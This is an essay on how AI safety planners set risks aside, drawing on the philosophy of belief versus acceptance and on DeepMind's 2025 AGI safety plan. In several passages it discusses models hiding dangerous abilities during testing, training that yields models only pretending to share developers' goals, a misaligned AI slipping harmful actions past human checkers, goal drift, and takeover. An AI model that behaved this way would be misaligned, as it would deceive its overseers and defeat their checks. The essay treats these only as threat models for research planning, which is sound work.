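# Acceptance and Belief in Choosing Which AI Risks to Set Aside

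## What it means to set an AI risk aside

AI safety researchers know of more ways that artificial intelligence could cause severe harm than they have time to work on, so every research plan leaves some out. Planners omit some risks because they think them very unlikely, and omit others for different reasons even though they consider them quite possible. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means deciding to treat it as true for the purposes of some task. This distinction helps in judging when it is reasonable to leave a risk out. But "we set this risk aside" can mean several things, as a real plan shows, and only some of them involve accepting anything.

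### What Google DeepMind left out

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published its plan for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). AGI is, roughly, AI that can do whatever mental work people can do. The paper focuses on systems that match or beat the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it covers only severe harm, meaning incidents big enough to significantly harm humanity. With most technology, a company can release a product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. A developer can't wait for a catastrophe to learn what to fix, so it has to prepare before it has the evidence, and it may well prepare for the wrong thing.

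The plan covers misuse, in which a user tells the AI system to do harm, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It omits three other groups of risks, each for a different reason.

Mistakes are cases where the system does harm without knowing it. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues think severe harm from mistakes is significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They reason that no adversary is trying to cause the harm, and that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare, though they admit this is partly because "severe" is such a high bar. They find the risk more plausible with an AI scientist that invents something terrible without seeing the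 danger, and in military uses, where competition could push armies into deploying systems too early.

Structural risks arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The plan describes these risks as serious, and its examples include humanity's gradual loss of control over politics and the economy. It does not address them because each one needs its own approach, often involving new norms or institutions, which a single AI developer is badly placed to create.

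In 2025, Shah and colleagues also deferred to later research two risks they considered more speculative. The first is goal drift. If a model reasoned so powerfully while in use that it reworked its basic concepts of the world, its goals, framed in the old concepts, might shift, and the safety it learned in training might lapse. Shah and colleagues judged that models' reasoning during use was much too weak for that. They expected AI systems to lag behind people at picking up new skills on the spot, and they noted that current designs give up some capacity for long step-by-step reasoning to make training faster. They asked for continued monitoring of how well models learn on the spot, so that someone notices when goal drift becomes plausible. The second risk is superintelligence, intelligence far beyond any human's. Nobody knows what abilities it would have, so nobody can yet design protections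 against them.

Deferral like this is safe only if people can see the danger coming. For that the authors lean on the last of five background assumptions. They assume that:

- developers will stay with the current paradigm of learning and search on growing amounts of computation and data;
- AI abilities will not stop at the human level;
- timelines are uncertain, with powerful systems plausible by 2030;
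- AI may come to speed up its own development;
- progress will be approximately continuous.

Continuity here means that general ability makes no large jumps relative to the inputs, which are computing power, data and research effort. Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be fast. If AI systems start doing the research, the inputs could grow very quickly, and ability could rise a great deal in a few months without any such jump. The paper's answer is that AI would have to speed up safety research as well.

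The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Google's Safety Plan*, praised the plan's openness but found its continuity assumption frightening. He thinks it fine to plan mostly for smooth progress, but wants at least a rough plan for a sudden jump. He also points out that smoothly rising abilities can produce abrupt changes in behaviour once a model crosses the point at which some new strategy begins to work. This worry seems harder to answer, because it could come true even if the continuity assumption is right. The plan does allow for sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general, and Mowshowitz fairly asks how large is too large.

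### Four ways of setting a threat aside

A planner usually sets aside a threat model, which is a specific account of how AI could cause severe harm, including the source of the danger and the route from it to the harm. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind plan, divides a threat model into two parts in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides giving his personal views. The development model covers how people come to build AGI, and the risk model covers how that AGI leads to catastrophe. A planner can doubt either part. DeepMind defers goal drift mostly because of a doubt about development, namely whether systems of the current kind will soon reason powerfully enough for it. It sets mistakes aside because it doubts the route from them to severe harm.

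Doubt is only one reason to leave out a threat model, and someone who leaves one out may be doing any of four things.

People who set an AI risk aside may believe that the threat is not real. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has called worries about an AI takeover "ridiculously overblown", and the linguist Emily Bender has called them "nonsense". *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on rival meanings of "AI alignment", quotes both. None of DeepMind's exclusions rests on this belief. Its exclusion of mistakes comes closest, but DeepMind only judges that danger much less likely than another and does not deny that it exists.

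They may premise its absence, that is, start a design or an argument from the claim that the threat is absent. The philosopher Adam Bales does this openly in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). To examine a catastrophe made up of many lesser harms that make one another worse, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, he assumes "without argument" that the coming decades will bring no AI agents with insatiable goals, like the one in a well-known thought experiment that conquers the world to make ever more paperclips. He wants readers to worry about his scenario as well as AI takeover, and makes the assumption only to keep the two inquiries separate. If the assumption is false, his conclusions about that future may not hold.

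DeepMind's plan makes the same type of assumption, and more depends on it. Its defence against misuse assumes that dangerous capabilities will appear in centrally developed frontier models. If someone could instead assemble a dangerous system from easily copied parts, safeguards on any one part would be useless, because an attacker could rebuild that part without them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail.

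A third possibility is that they decline to work on the threat and leave open whether it is real. DeepMind's paper takes this approach to structural risks, and it does not require anyone to accept, even provisionally, that the threat is absent. Similarly, a heart surgeon who does not treat cancer takes no view on whether a patient has it, unless the surgeon also certifies that the patient is in good general health. A developer that declines to study structural risks but later argues without qualification that its system is safe has begun to use their absence as a premise, perhaps without noticing.

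Researchers can decline to address a risk without denying it, as two DeepMind papers illustrate. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) considers the possibility that general intelligence will first emerge from a network of cooperating AI agents, none of them generally intelligent alone, and calls it highly plausible. The April plan sets aside a similar scenario by assuming centralised development. Sébastien Krier co-wrote both papers, and could consistently do so.

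Finally, they may postpone the work, as DeepMind did with goal drift and superintelligence. Mowshowitz's headings show the contrast with declining. He puts the deferred risks under "A Problem For Future Earth" and the limits of Google's responsibility under "That's Not My Department". Unlike declining, postponing requires supposing that the threat will not arrive before the work is done, though the threat may be entirely real.

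Mowshowitz suspected that the premise about timing was already wrong for goal drift. Two experiments lend this suspicion only weak support. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave AI agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals over very long stretches of text. All the agents tended to drift more when the task demanded adaptation over a long period and when the experimenters applied pressure. Newer agents did better in the stock-trading simulation of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), mostly holding to their assigned goal under pressure. But when the experimenters started them off with the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed, they often took on its drift and failed to correct course. The support is weak because both experiments measured departures from an instruction and did not test whether a model's goals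 shift because it has reworked its concepts, which is what DeepMind deferred.

A team can also decline work and later take it up without ever thinking the problem was unreal. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommend the 2025 plan as the best account of their team's overall vision. But the team used to avoid working on the alignment of Google's current Gemini models, because the work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It now does this work, partly because near-future Gemini models might themselves drive AI research.

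### Credence, expected loss and stakes

The probability of a threat does not settle whether to work on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, broke the argument that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and put a probability on each. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin. Together the probabilities gave 5%, according to *Threat Model Literature Review* (DeepMind safety team, 2022). Carlsmith would go a little higher, because catastrophe could happen even if one of the six claims is false. Someone with a credence (a degree of confidence expressed as a probability) of 5% may well believe that the catastrophe will not happen, but they could still sensibly spend a career trying to prevent it.

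The reason is expected loss, which is the credence multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a research team gives threat A a credence of 2% and thinks it would do 1,000 units of harm, and gives threat B a credence of 30% and thinks it would do 50 units. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units from A and 0.30 × 50 = 15 units from B, so A is the bigger danger even though it is far less likely.

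The team may still do more good by working on B, even though A is the larger risk. Suppose a year's work would cut the harm from A only to 900 units, but would cut the harm from B to 10. A year on A would then prevent 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of expected harm, and a year on B would prevent 0.30 × 40 = 12. The team can therefore choose B while recording A as the larger risk. DeepMind's treatment of structural risks follows roughly this reasoning, though it includes no numbers.

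The stakes of acting on a premise are how much worse things go if it is false, and they depend on what the premise is used for. If the team uses "A is absent" only to pick its research topic, and is wrong, the mistake adds at most the 100 units of harm that a year's work on A would have prevented. Now suppose that A, if real, would come about through the release of a product, and that holding the product back would mean a loss of 5 units. If the team releases it on the premise that A is absent, and is wrong, the result is 1,000 units of harm instead of a loss of 5. The stakes are then 995, compared with at most 100 in the first case, though the team's credence in A is 2% in both.

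With real threats, every number in such a calculation is open to dispute. DeepMind's reviewers noted, among other weaknesses, that Carlsmith's report gave little detail to support the 65% probability it assigned to its opening claim, that people will be able to build the relevant kind of AI system at a feasible cost.

### Disagreement about the threats themselves

Experts disagree greatly about how likely we are to lose control of AI, and some call it implausible, according to an account of the 2026 International AI Safety Report by ASIS, an association of security professionals. People can agree on how a threat would unfold without agreeing on its probability. In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), DeepMind's AGI safety team asked which route would be most likely if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe, whatever the chance of that. They agreed on an outline in which a system trained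 on flawed feedback learns goals that nobody intended, hides them and seeks power. Their literature survey found much less on catastrophes that come from several AI systems interacting, and they said they had not analysed that case much themselves.

Outside such a group, people disagree about what sort of thing the danger is. Jha and colleagues describe three ideals that researchers pursue under the name "alignment":

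- Under Task Reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what its users or developers want it to do.
- Under Social Judiciousness, it is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people actually use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
- Under Takeover Avoidance, it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The fear is of a system cleverer than people that conceals its aims until nobody can stop it.

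Jha and colleagues find two broad classes of threat model behind these ideals. The first is harm from misdirected competence, which comes from systems that are very good at something and includes every case of takeover. The second is harm from incompetence, which comes from systems that are bad at something, such as policing software that has learned shallow or biased associations from its data. Researchers who care about Social Judiciousness worry about both classes. Jha and colleagues think Task Reliability does not rest on a threat model. The two classes need different remedies, and work that helps against one threat can worsen another.

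These classes do not match DeepMind's. Jha and colleagues class biased policing software as a harm from incompetence. Shah and colleagues list a similar harm, biased decisions on loan applications, under misalignment rather than among the mistakes that DeepMind excludes, because the fault lies in the model and not in its surroundings. Anyone told that DeepMind "set mistakes aside" needs its definition of a mistake to know which risks it excluded.

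Jha and colleagues also argue that the dispute between the ideals is partly about facts. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they reason, so researchers who prefer another ideal must do so because they find takeover implausible. This overlooks researchers who set takeover aside for other reasons. A researcher might put the chance of takeover at 5%, think other people are better placed to prevent it, and spend twenty years working on bias in policing software. Some of the critics Jha and colleagues cite complain that speculative risks distract from concrete harms, and a person could hold that view while assigning almost any probability to takeover.

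## Acceptance and how it differs from belief

A planner who adopts the premise that a threat is absent treats that claim as true but may well not believe it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called this acceptance and distinguished it from belief in a 1989 article and a 1992 book, *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*. The philosopher Michael Bratman published a rival account in 1992. Both accounts explain how someone can leave a risk out of one piece of reasoning but include it in another.

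### Cohen's account

Cohen defines belief as a disposition, when thinking about a claim p, "normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p". Acceptance, for Cohen, is a policy of "deeming, positing, or postulating" p, which means using p as a premise when working out what to think or do in some setting, even if p does not feel true. Alston quotes both definitions in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*.

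In Cohen's example, a lawyer accepts for professional purposes that his client is not guilty, though he does not believe it. He plans the defence from that premise, asking which witnesses must be mistaken and who else could have committed the crime. Scientists do something similar. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) gives the classic case of someone using Newton's laws to calculate where a projectile will land, although the evidence for relativity shows that those laws are not exactly true.

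Cohen drew several contrasts between the two attitudes, and three of them matter for planning.

People can decide to accept a claim, but they cannot decide to believe it. Alston remarks that if he tried to make himself believe that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he "wouldn't know what button to push". He could read only one side of a question and hope that his opinion shifted, but that is slow and may fail. His example of acceptance is the captain of a defending American football team, who has to guess the opponents' next play. The captain thinks a run through the middle is most likely but is far from sure, and he decides to line up his players on the premise that it is coming. There are limits to what he can decide to accept, since Alston thinks he could not have accepted that the opposing quarterback would take the ball and run the wrong way.

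Belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to complete certainty, while acceptance is all or nothing. Everyday speech blurs this difference because, as *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief* (2009) points out, people talk of belief both as a level of confidence and as something a person simply has or lacks. The captain may be 60% sure of the run, but he either reasons from it or he doesn't. An accepted claim can still be about a probability. On Lennertz's account, people with vague credences manage to act by accepting, for the decision at hand, that the probability is some particular number. A researcher can likewise accept outright, as a premise, that there is a 10% chance of a given threat.

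The third contrast is that acceptance, according to Cohen, is closed under the deductions a person recognises, while belief is not. If the lawyer accepts that his client was at home all evening, accepts that the thief was in the shop at nine, and sees what follows, he is committed to accepting that his client is not the thief. He can avoid this only by giving up one of the premises. Someone who believes the premises and sees the same implication has no such commitment, because he may not feel convinced of the conclusion. Closure becomes awkward for anyone who accepts many slightly doubtful premises at once.

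Alston thinks Cohen puts too much weight on feeling. In his view, someone who believes a claim also tends to affirm it when asked, draw inferences from it, act on it, and be surprised to learn that it is false. Acceptance brings nearly all of these tendencies and lacks only the sense that the claim is true. If he is right, acceptance and belief produce much the same behavior, and nobody can tell from a safety plan's premises what its writers believe.

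### Bratman's acceptance in a context

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that what a person reasonably accepts can change from one context to the next while their beliefs stay the same. In Bratman's account, people have limited time and attention and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, so they settle part of a plan early and fill in the rest as they go. Their beliefs normally supply the background for this planning, but practical pressures sometimes give them reason to add something they do not believe to that background or to leave out something they do believe.

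In his main example, he is planning a building project and has to decide whether to do it all at once or in two stages. The carpenter, the plumber and the others can each give only a range of possible costs. He takes it for granted that each will charge the top of the range, and asks whether he could still pay. Suppose the ranges are $8,000 to $12,000, $5,000 to $9,000 and $10,000 to $14,000, and he has $32,000. The top figures add up to $35,000, so he splits the project. If someone offered him a bet on the final cost, with the money going to the closest guess, he would guess nearer the middle, perhaps $29,000. He has the same information in both cases. He uses the higher figure for the plan because running out of money would hurt him much more than a delay, and the middle figure for the bet because guessing too high is as bad as guessing too low.

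Differences in how bad the possible errors would be are one of five kinds of pressure in Bratman's essay. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, lists the others as the need to simplify one's reasoning, the needs of cooperation, special relations to particular people, and the preconditions of any practical reasoning. Bratman illustrates special relations with a close friend accused of a terrible crime. The evidence is strong, but the friend insists that he is innocent. Bratman might reasonably take the friend's innocence for granted out of loyalty when deciding whom to invite to dinner, but he should not do so if he is on the jury. A soldier in a war zone illustrates the preconditions of practical reasoning. He writes a letter one morning saying he doubts he will live through the day, and then plans his tour of the battlefield on the premise that he will be there to carry it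 out, because he could hardly plan the day otherwise.

The same person can accept a claim for one purpose and refuse it for another because some reasons for accepting it apply only to a particular purpose. Loyalty to a friend accused of a crime can count when choosing dinner guests, but not when reaching a verdict. Evidence of the friend's guilt supports that conclusion equally in both cases. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, notes that it would be odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the planet closest to the sun. It is not odd, however, for a lawyer to accept her client's innocence in court but not at brunch with her friends.

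Cohen says that people accept whatever they use as a premise, including things they also believe. Soter reads Bratman as using the term more narrowly, only for cases where someone overrides the premise their beliefs would supply by default. She follows him because those are the cases that need a psychological explanation. Cohen's usage is more useful for research plans, because readers can see a plan's premises but seldom how confident each author was in them.

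### Supposition, pretence and other neighbours

Bratman insists that acceptance is more than supposition or pretence. People suppose something to find out what would follow from it. Soter can suppose that the speed of light is different, or that a horde of angry elephants is waiting outside her apartment, without acting on either. To accept that the elephants are there, she would have to stay indoors and keep treating them as real for as long as she held the premise. She grants that the line between supposition and acceptance is hard to draw. Adam Bales's assumption that there will be no AI agents with insatiable goals is close to that line, because he designs nothing around the assumption.

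Pretence concerns outward behaviour. A company spokesman who tells reporters that a threat is imaginary, but privately keeps money aside in case it is real, is pretending. Someone who accepts that the threat is absent plans on that basis in private too. Soter gives the same answer to the complaint that acceptance is just "acting as if", since acceptance covers a person's own thinking and planning as well as outward behaviour.

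Assertion differs from both acceptance and belief because it is addressed to somebody. Alston separates the mental act of accepting from the spoken act of assent, and either can occur without the other, as when someone lies or keeps a premise private. The two are still connected. Schiller, in *Directing Thought*, suggests that people assert things to signal that they can be relied on to act as though the information were true, and to encourage others to be reliable in the same way. If so, a laboratory that announces "this model does not pursue goals of its own" invites others to rely on a claim that it may have accepted only for one narrow task.

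Alston also distinguishes accepting a claim from adopting it as a working hypothesis. He thinks the football captain could adopt a claim as a working hypothesis without accepting it, since acceptance involves a more positive attitude to the claim. Cohen's definition requires only a policy of using the claim as a premise in one context. Many assumptions in AI safety plans would count as acceptances for Cohen but perhaps only as working hypotheses for Alston.

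Two other philosophers use "acceptance" in ways that are easy to confuse with Cohen's. Bas van Fraassen applies it to scientific theories. In the passages Paglieri quotes, a scientist who accepts a theory believes it is empirically adequate, meaning that its claims about observable things are true, even for things nobody will ever observe. The scientist also commits to using the theory's concepts to tackle new phenomena. So a physicist might accept a theory of electrons while having no opinion on whether electrons exist. This kind of acceptance includes a substantial belief. The lawyer has no matching belief about his client, and may expect the observable evidence to go against him.

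Robert Stalnaker uses "acceptance" for a broad family of attitudes that involve treating a claim as true for some reason and ignoring, at least for a while, the possibility that it is false. Belief is the most basic of these attitudes, because the simplest reason to treat a claim as true is that one thinks it is. Other reasons include simplifying an inquiry, presuming innocence to be fair and planning for contingencies. In one of his examples, Alice mentions "the man drinking a martini" at a party. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he accepts her description for the conversation because he can tell whom she means and the drink does not matter. Unlike Cohen and Bratman, Stalnaker counts every belief as an acceptance. Bratman's builder seems to be a counterexample, since he believes that the project will probably cost about $29,000 but does not plan on that figure.

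### Whether acceptance is anything extra

Paglieri doubts that Bratman's cases call for a new attitude. He argues that ordinary beliefs and goals explain each of them. The builder splits the project because he believes that a cost at the top of the range is unlikely but possible, and that it would put him in serious financial trouble, which he wants to avoid. The man with the accused friend has the same beliefs at dinner as on the jury, but he wants to be loyal in one place and to reach a true verdict in the other. The soldier wants to do his duty and thinks that despair would keep him from it. Paglieri considers "acceptance" at best a shorthand with no exact definition, and a misleading one. It seems strange to say that the builder accepts that costs will soar when he merely wants to run no risk of it.

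Cases of simplification, which are closest to what researchers do, provide even less support for Bratman's distinction. Paglieri reports that Bratman admitted these cases do not settle whether acceptance and belief are distinct.

The best reply is that beliefs and goals do explain why the builder adopts his premise, but don't settle what he reasons from afterwards. A second builder with the same beliefs, savings and fear of debt could instead estimate the probability of each possible total and decide how large a chance of overspending to tolerate. The two may reach the same decision, but they do different calculations and would make different mistakes. If a fourth contractor turns up, the first builder adds another top figure, while the second recalculates the whole distribution. Only the first has adopted a policy of reasoning from the premise, which is how Cohen defines acceptance. Paglieri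 could answer that a policy is a kind of goal, but then his inventory would already include what Cohen calls acceptance, and they would have little left to disagree about.

Paglieri would keep the word "acceptance". He proposes that to accept p is to be disposed to act on p, or to believe it, on condition that one believes something else, q. Someone who believes p is ready to act on it whatever the circumstances. Paglieri regards these conditional dispositions as basic, partly because of a result in probability theory. If accepting "if A, then B" were the same as believing a statement, the probability of that statement would have to equal the probability of B given A. David Lewis proved that, outside trivial cases, no statement can satisfy this in general.

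His proposal explains why acceptance varies with context. The person's disposition stays the same, but only some contexts meet its condition. The proposal also suggests that anyone writing a plan should state that condition, q. Google DeepMind more or less did so when it tied its decision to defer goal drift to models' still weak reasoning during use. If planners write only "we assume no goal drift", readers have to guess when the assumption stops applying.

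### Acceptance as a substitute for belief

Soter approaches acceptance through the ethics of belief, the study of what people ought to believe. Some philosophers think people can have moral reasons to believe things against their evidence. But if nobody can believe at will, it is hard to see how anyone could have a duty to do so. Soter proposes that many of these supposed duties are duties to accept.

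Soter (2025), in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, describes Mateo, who has good evidence that his best friend Shelby cheated in a statistics exam. A reliable teaching assistant saw her staring at her inner arm, where there is now a smudge of ink. She has cheated before and lied about it, and this time she did much better than usual. Strict evidentialists, who hold that only evidence bears on what to believe, say that Mateo should think she probably cheated and at most behave as if she had not. Their opponents say that friendship can require him to believe she is innocent. Soter argues that Mateo may keep his assessment of the evidence but should accept that nobody has shown her to be guilty. He then speaks up for her, gives her an important part in the next group project, and stops himself from dwelling on the last time she cheated.

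Accepting something takes effort. On what Soter calls the gating view, a person who accepts something has to notice when the contrary belief is about to affect a thought or an action, block it, and redirect the thinking. She compares this to keeping a straight face while disgusted, which suppresses the effects of the disgust without removing it. Psychologists have found that such suppression takes mental effort and interferes with other demanding tasks. Soter infers that acceptance is also tiring, that people will slip back into relying on their beliefs when distracted, and that accepting something across the whole of one's life is much harder than accepting it for one meeting. Her evidence is indirect, because the experiments she relies on concern emotions. The effort involved also gives her a further reply to Paglieri, which is that a believer and a perfectly successful accepter might draw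 all the same conclusions, but the believer would do so without trying, while the accepter would have to take each step deliberately.

Soter's account covers blocking low confidence and uncertainty as well as firm belief, and she thinks people can choose what to put in place of what they block. Someone who believes that Joe stole the money might reason as if Joe were innocent, as if Amy took it, or as if nobody knew who did. A researcher who is unsure about a threat can similarly choose to take its absence as a premise or to leave the question open.

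Other philosophers separate credence from full belief, a settled state that closes inquiry. Acceptance might be full belief in this sense, but Soter thinks it is too early to tell, since nobody yet knows how the mind realises either state. She also warns that people who accept something for a long time may end up believing it, because accepting it affects which evidence they look for.

### One researcher, two tasks

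Suppose a researcher has a 10% credence in a threat model in which a new AI model can carry out serious cyberattacks but hides this ability during testing, so its developer releases it by mistake. This month she is designing a ten-day experiment to find out which of two ways of wording test questions gives steadier scores, and also advising the developer on whether to release the model.

Adding a check for hidden abilities to the experiment would take four more days. If she leaves it out and the model is hiding something, she will have wasted the ten days. The expected waste is 0.10 × 10 = 1 day, which is less than four, so she accepts that the model is hiding nothing and leaves out the check. The check would be worth adding only if her credence that the model is hiding something were above 40%.

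For the release, suppose that holding the model back would do 5 units of harm, and that releasing a model able to carry out these attacks would do 1,000. The company should release it only if the chance that it has the ability is below 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%. Her estimate of 10% is twenty times that, so she refuses to accept for the release that the model lacks the ability, although she accepted this for the experiment.

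She has not contradicted herself. She states a decision when she says "I will treat the model as hiding nothing while I design this experiment", and a degree of confidence when she says "there is a 10% chance that it is hiding something". Bratman's builder can likewise plan for $35,000 and bet on $29,000. She needs only one opinion about the model, since the same 10% supports both choices.

She would be inconsistent if she gave her laboratory a probability of 10% and the company 1% on the same evidence, because credence should depend only on the evidence. She also has to keep her premise throughout the experiment or withdraw it. If some scores are strange, she cannot attribute them to the model hiding its ability and still treat the other scores as accurate measures of that ability.

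A researcher with no settled credence could also go wrong by accepting different figures for different decisions. Lennertz discusses Adam Elga's puzzle about someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is a vague 10% to 80%. This person is offered two bets in quick succession. The first pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But suppose the person accepts an 80% chance of rain when considering the first bet. Its expected value is then −$5, and the person turns it down. If the person then accepts a 10% chance for the second bet, its expected value is −$7.50, so the person refuses that too and misses the guaranteed $5. Elga thinks that refusing both is always irrational. Sarah Moss, whom Lennertz follows, thinks it can be reasonable if the person has truly had second thoughts, though people can seldom change their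 minds so fast. A researcher who could put the chance of hidden abilities anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, and who picked whichever figure suited the task, would be open to similar losses.

The researcher with the steady 10% is most likely to go wrong by carrying a result from her experiment into her advice on release. Suppose the model fails every hacking question in her experiment, under both wordings. If it is hiding nothing, she puts the chance that it can carry out the attacks at 0.2%, allowing for ordinary flaws in the questions. That is under the 0.5% limit, and the expected harm of release is only 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 units. But a model that hid its ability would have failed the questions too, so her credence in hiding is still about 10%. When she includes that possibility, the chance that the model has the ability is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.002 = 0.1018, and the expected harm is about 102 units.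 If she tells the company "our experiment found that the model can't do this", her advice relies on the premise that the model is hiding nothing, which she refused to accept for that purpose. She can tell them that if the model was trying, it almost certainly lacks the ability, and that she thinks there is a 10% chance it was hiding the ability.

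## Why researchers work from assumptions they doubt

The researcher who left a check out of her experiment accepted a premise more convenient than her beliefs. Alignment researchers also do the reverse when they plan for AI systems, rivals and governments worse than they expect.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave six reasons for assuming that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. He wrote the list after noticing that he had been mixing up two of them. Mary Phuong, who commented on the post, suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the cases where they do, whether or not you expect them. Only evidence can settle what to believe, but someone can concentrate on a bad case without evidence that it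 is likely, as long as they have a reason to accept it as a premise for the work.

Three of the six reasons are evidence. One is that an opponent is working against you. If a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss. Harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones, but that doesn't protect the checkers, because the AI isn't choosing at random.

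Another reason is an argument Shlegeris cites from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, that training has more ways of producing a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals than one that reliably shares them. Training adjusts the model only to score well, so if most high-scoring models are pretenders, it will probably produce one, even though nobody intends it to.

Shlegeris had confused these two reasons, which call for different work. Suppose 1,000 possible models would score equally well in training, and ten of them are misaligned. If training in effect picks one at random, the risk of getting a misaligned model is 1%, and a method that rules out five of the ten roughly halves it. But if training has already produced a misaligned model that can get past its developers' checks in ten ways, blocking five of those ways achieves almost nothing, because the model will use one of the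 others.

The remaining piece of evidence, which Ryan Greenblatt suggested, is that people plan too optimistically. A team whose past projects took twice as long as it predicted should probably double its next prediction. This is a reason to be less sure of a plan for dealing with a threat, though not to fear any particular threat.

The point about opponents is easy to apply too broadly. A researcher might be 95% sure that a misaligned AI would get past her checks but think there is only a 5% chance that her AI is misaligned. If she designs the checks as though it were misaligned, she accepts a premise she does not believe.

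Shlegeris's other three reasons support only acceptance. Researchers may want a solution general enough to work in bad conditions. They may have more influence over the outcome in bad conditions than in good ones. Or they may face many unlikely failures that each deserve somebody's attention, whatever their combined risk. He doubts, for example, that a terrorist will get a job labeling an AI's training data and corrupt the data. But he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible, and that some people should work on preventing them.

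The two groups of reasons call for different replies when somebody objects that a scenario is far-fetched. A researcher who believes in the scenario has to answer the objection, for instance by showing that an opponent would seek out just such a strange action, while one who has only accepted it can agree and keep working from it. Shlegeris's list of things to say when challenged is useful because anyone who gives the wrong reply has probably lost track of why they made the assumption, though one reader complained that he had merely listed replies.

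### The cryptographer's eavesdropper

The clearest case of accepting a bad scenario without believing it comes from cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read everything they sent. Shlegeris imagines somebody objecting that this is unrealistically pessimistic, since nobody is spying on most messages. The cryptographer agrees, but she works from the assumption anyway because it is simple and the result will be useful either way. If she finds a method that defeats the eavesdropper, it will also work when the eavesdropper reads only some messages or does not exist. If she finds that no method can, she learns that people who want privacy must find another way to stop spies from intercepting their messages.

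This is acceptance in Cohen's sense. Off duty, the same cryptographer can send her lunch order unencrypted without contradicting herself.

Alignment researchers make similar assumptions. Many look for safety methods that a developer could use without falling behind careless rivals, on the assumption that governments and companies will not cooperate at all. Most do not believe this, but they want methods that would work even if it were true. Others work on relaxed adversarial training, which trains a model against descriptions of dangerous situations that nobody can construct in full. They assume that they will have no tools for reading the model's inner workings. They expect to have some, but they want a method that does not depend on them.

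Working from a pessimistic assumption helps only if the assumed scenario is at least as bad as the real one in every way that matters to the solution. An unbreakable cipher doesn't protect someone whose computer secretly records each keystroke, because the cryptographer assumed that a spy could only intercept messages in transit. The problem must also remain solvable under the assumption, and in machine learning it often doesn't. If the data a model receives after training could be anything, no training method can guarantee good predictions. Shlegeris defends pessimistic assumptions only until someone convinces him that they make the problem impossible.

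Someone who assumes there is no threat runs the opposite danger. A cryptographer wastes some effort if she guards against an eavesdropper who doesn't exist, but she gives away her clients' secrets if she wrongly assumes that nobody is listening.

### Where extra effort counts most

The argument about influence needs some mathematics. Let *a* be the amount of alignment progress people make and *d* the difficulty of the problem. Suppose the probability of success, *p*, follows a logistic curve in the difference between them:

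*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

The curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat where progress falls far short of the difficulty or far exceeds it, and steepest where the two are equal and *p* is 50%. Its slope, which is the value of a little more progress, is

d*p*/d*a* = *p*(1 − *p*)

This is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 when *p* is 1% or 99%. A small advance therefore does about 25 times as much good when the odds are even as when success is almost certain or very unlikely.

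Shlegeris took the idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, an investor asks a security expert to help a company building drones that will buy and sell goods. The head of the company does not take security seriously, but the investor hopes that advice could raise the company's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. The expert answers that help multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. Tactful advice might improve the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, but both round to a 0% chance. A project that started with a 15% chance would be worth helping, because the same fivefold improvement in its odds would raise that chance to about 47%.

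Researchers do not know how hard alignment is, so they also have to weigh how likely each level of difficulty is. Suppose an optimist gives 80% to alignment being easy, with a 99% chance of success, and 20% to its being hard, with a 50% chance. A unit of progress that helps only if alignment is easy is worth 0.8 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.008 to her, and one that helps only if it is hard is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. She should work on the hard case, where her effort does about six times as much good, even though she thinks alignment is probably easy. The easy case would become the better choice only if her credence in the hard case fell below about 4%.

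A pessimist might think there is an 80% chance that alignment is nearly hopeless, with a 1% chance of success, and a 20% chance that it is merely hard, with a 50% chance of success. By the same calculation, he should also work on the hard case, although he would be pleasantly surprised if it turned out to be true. He puts the overall chance of success at 11% and the optimist puts it at 89%, yet they choose the same research, and neither believes the premise behind it. Shlegeris observed that many prominent alignment researchers put the chance of catastrophe well below 50%, and that for basically this reason they often study scenarios worse than they expect.

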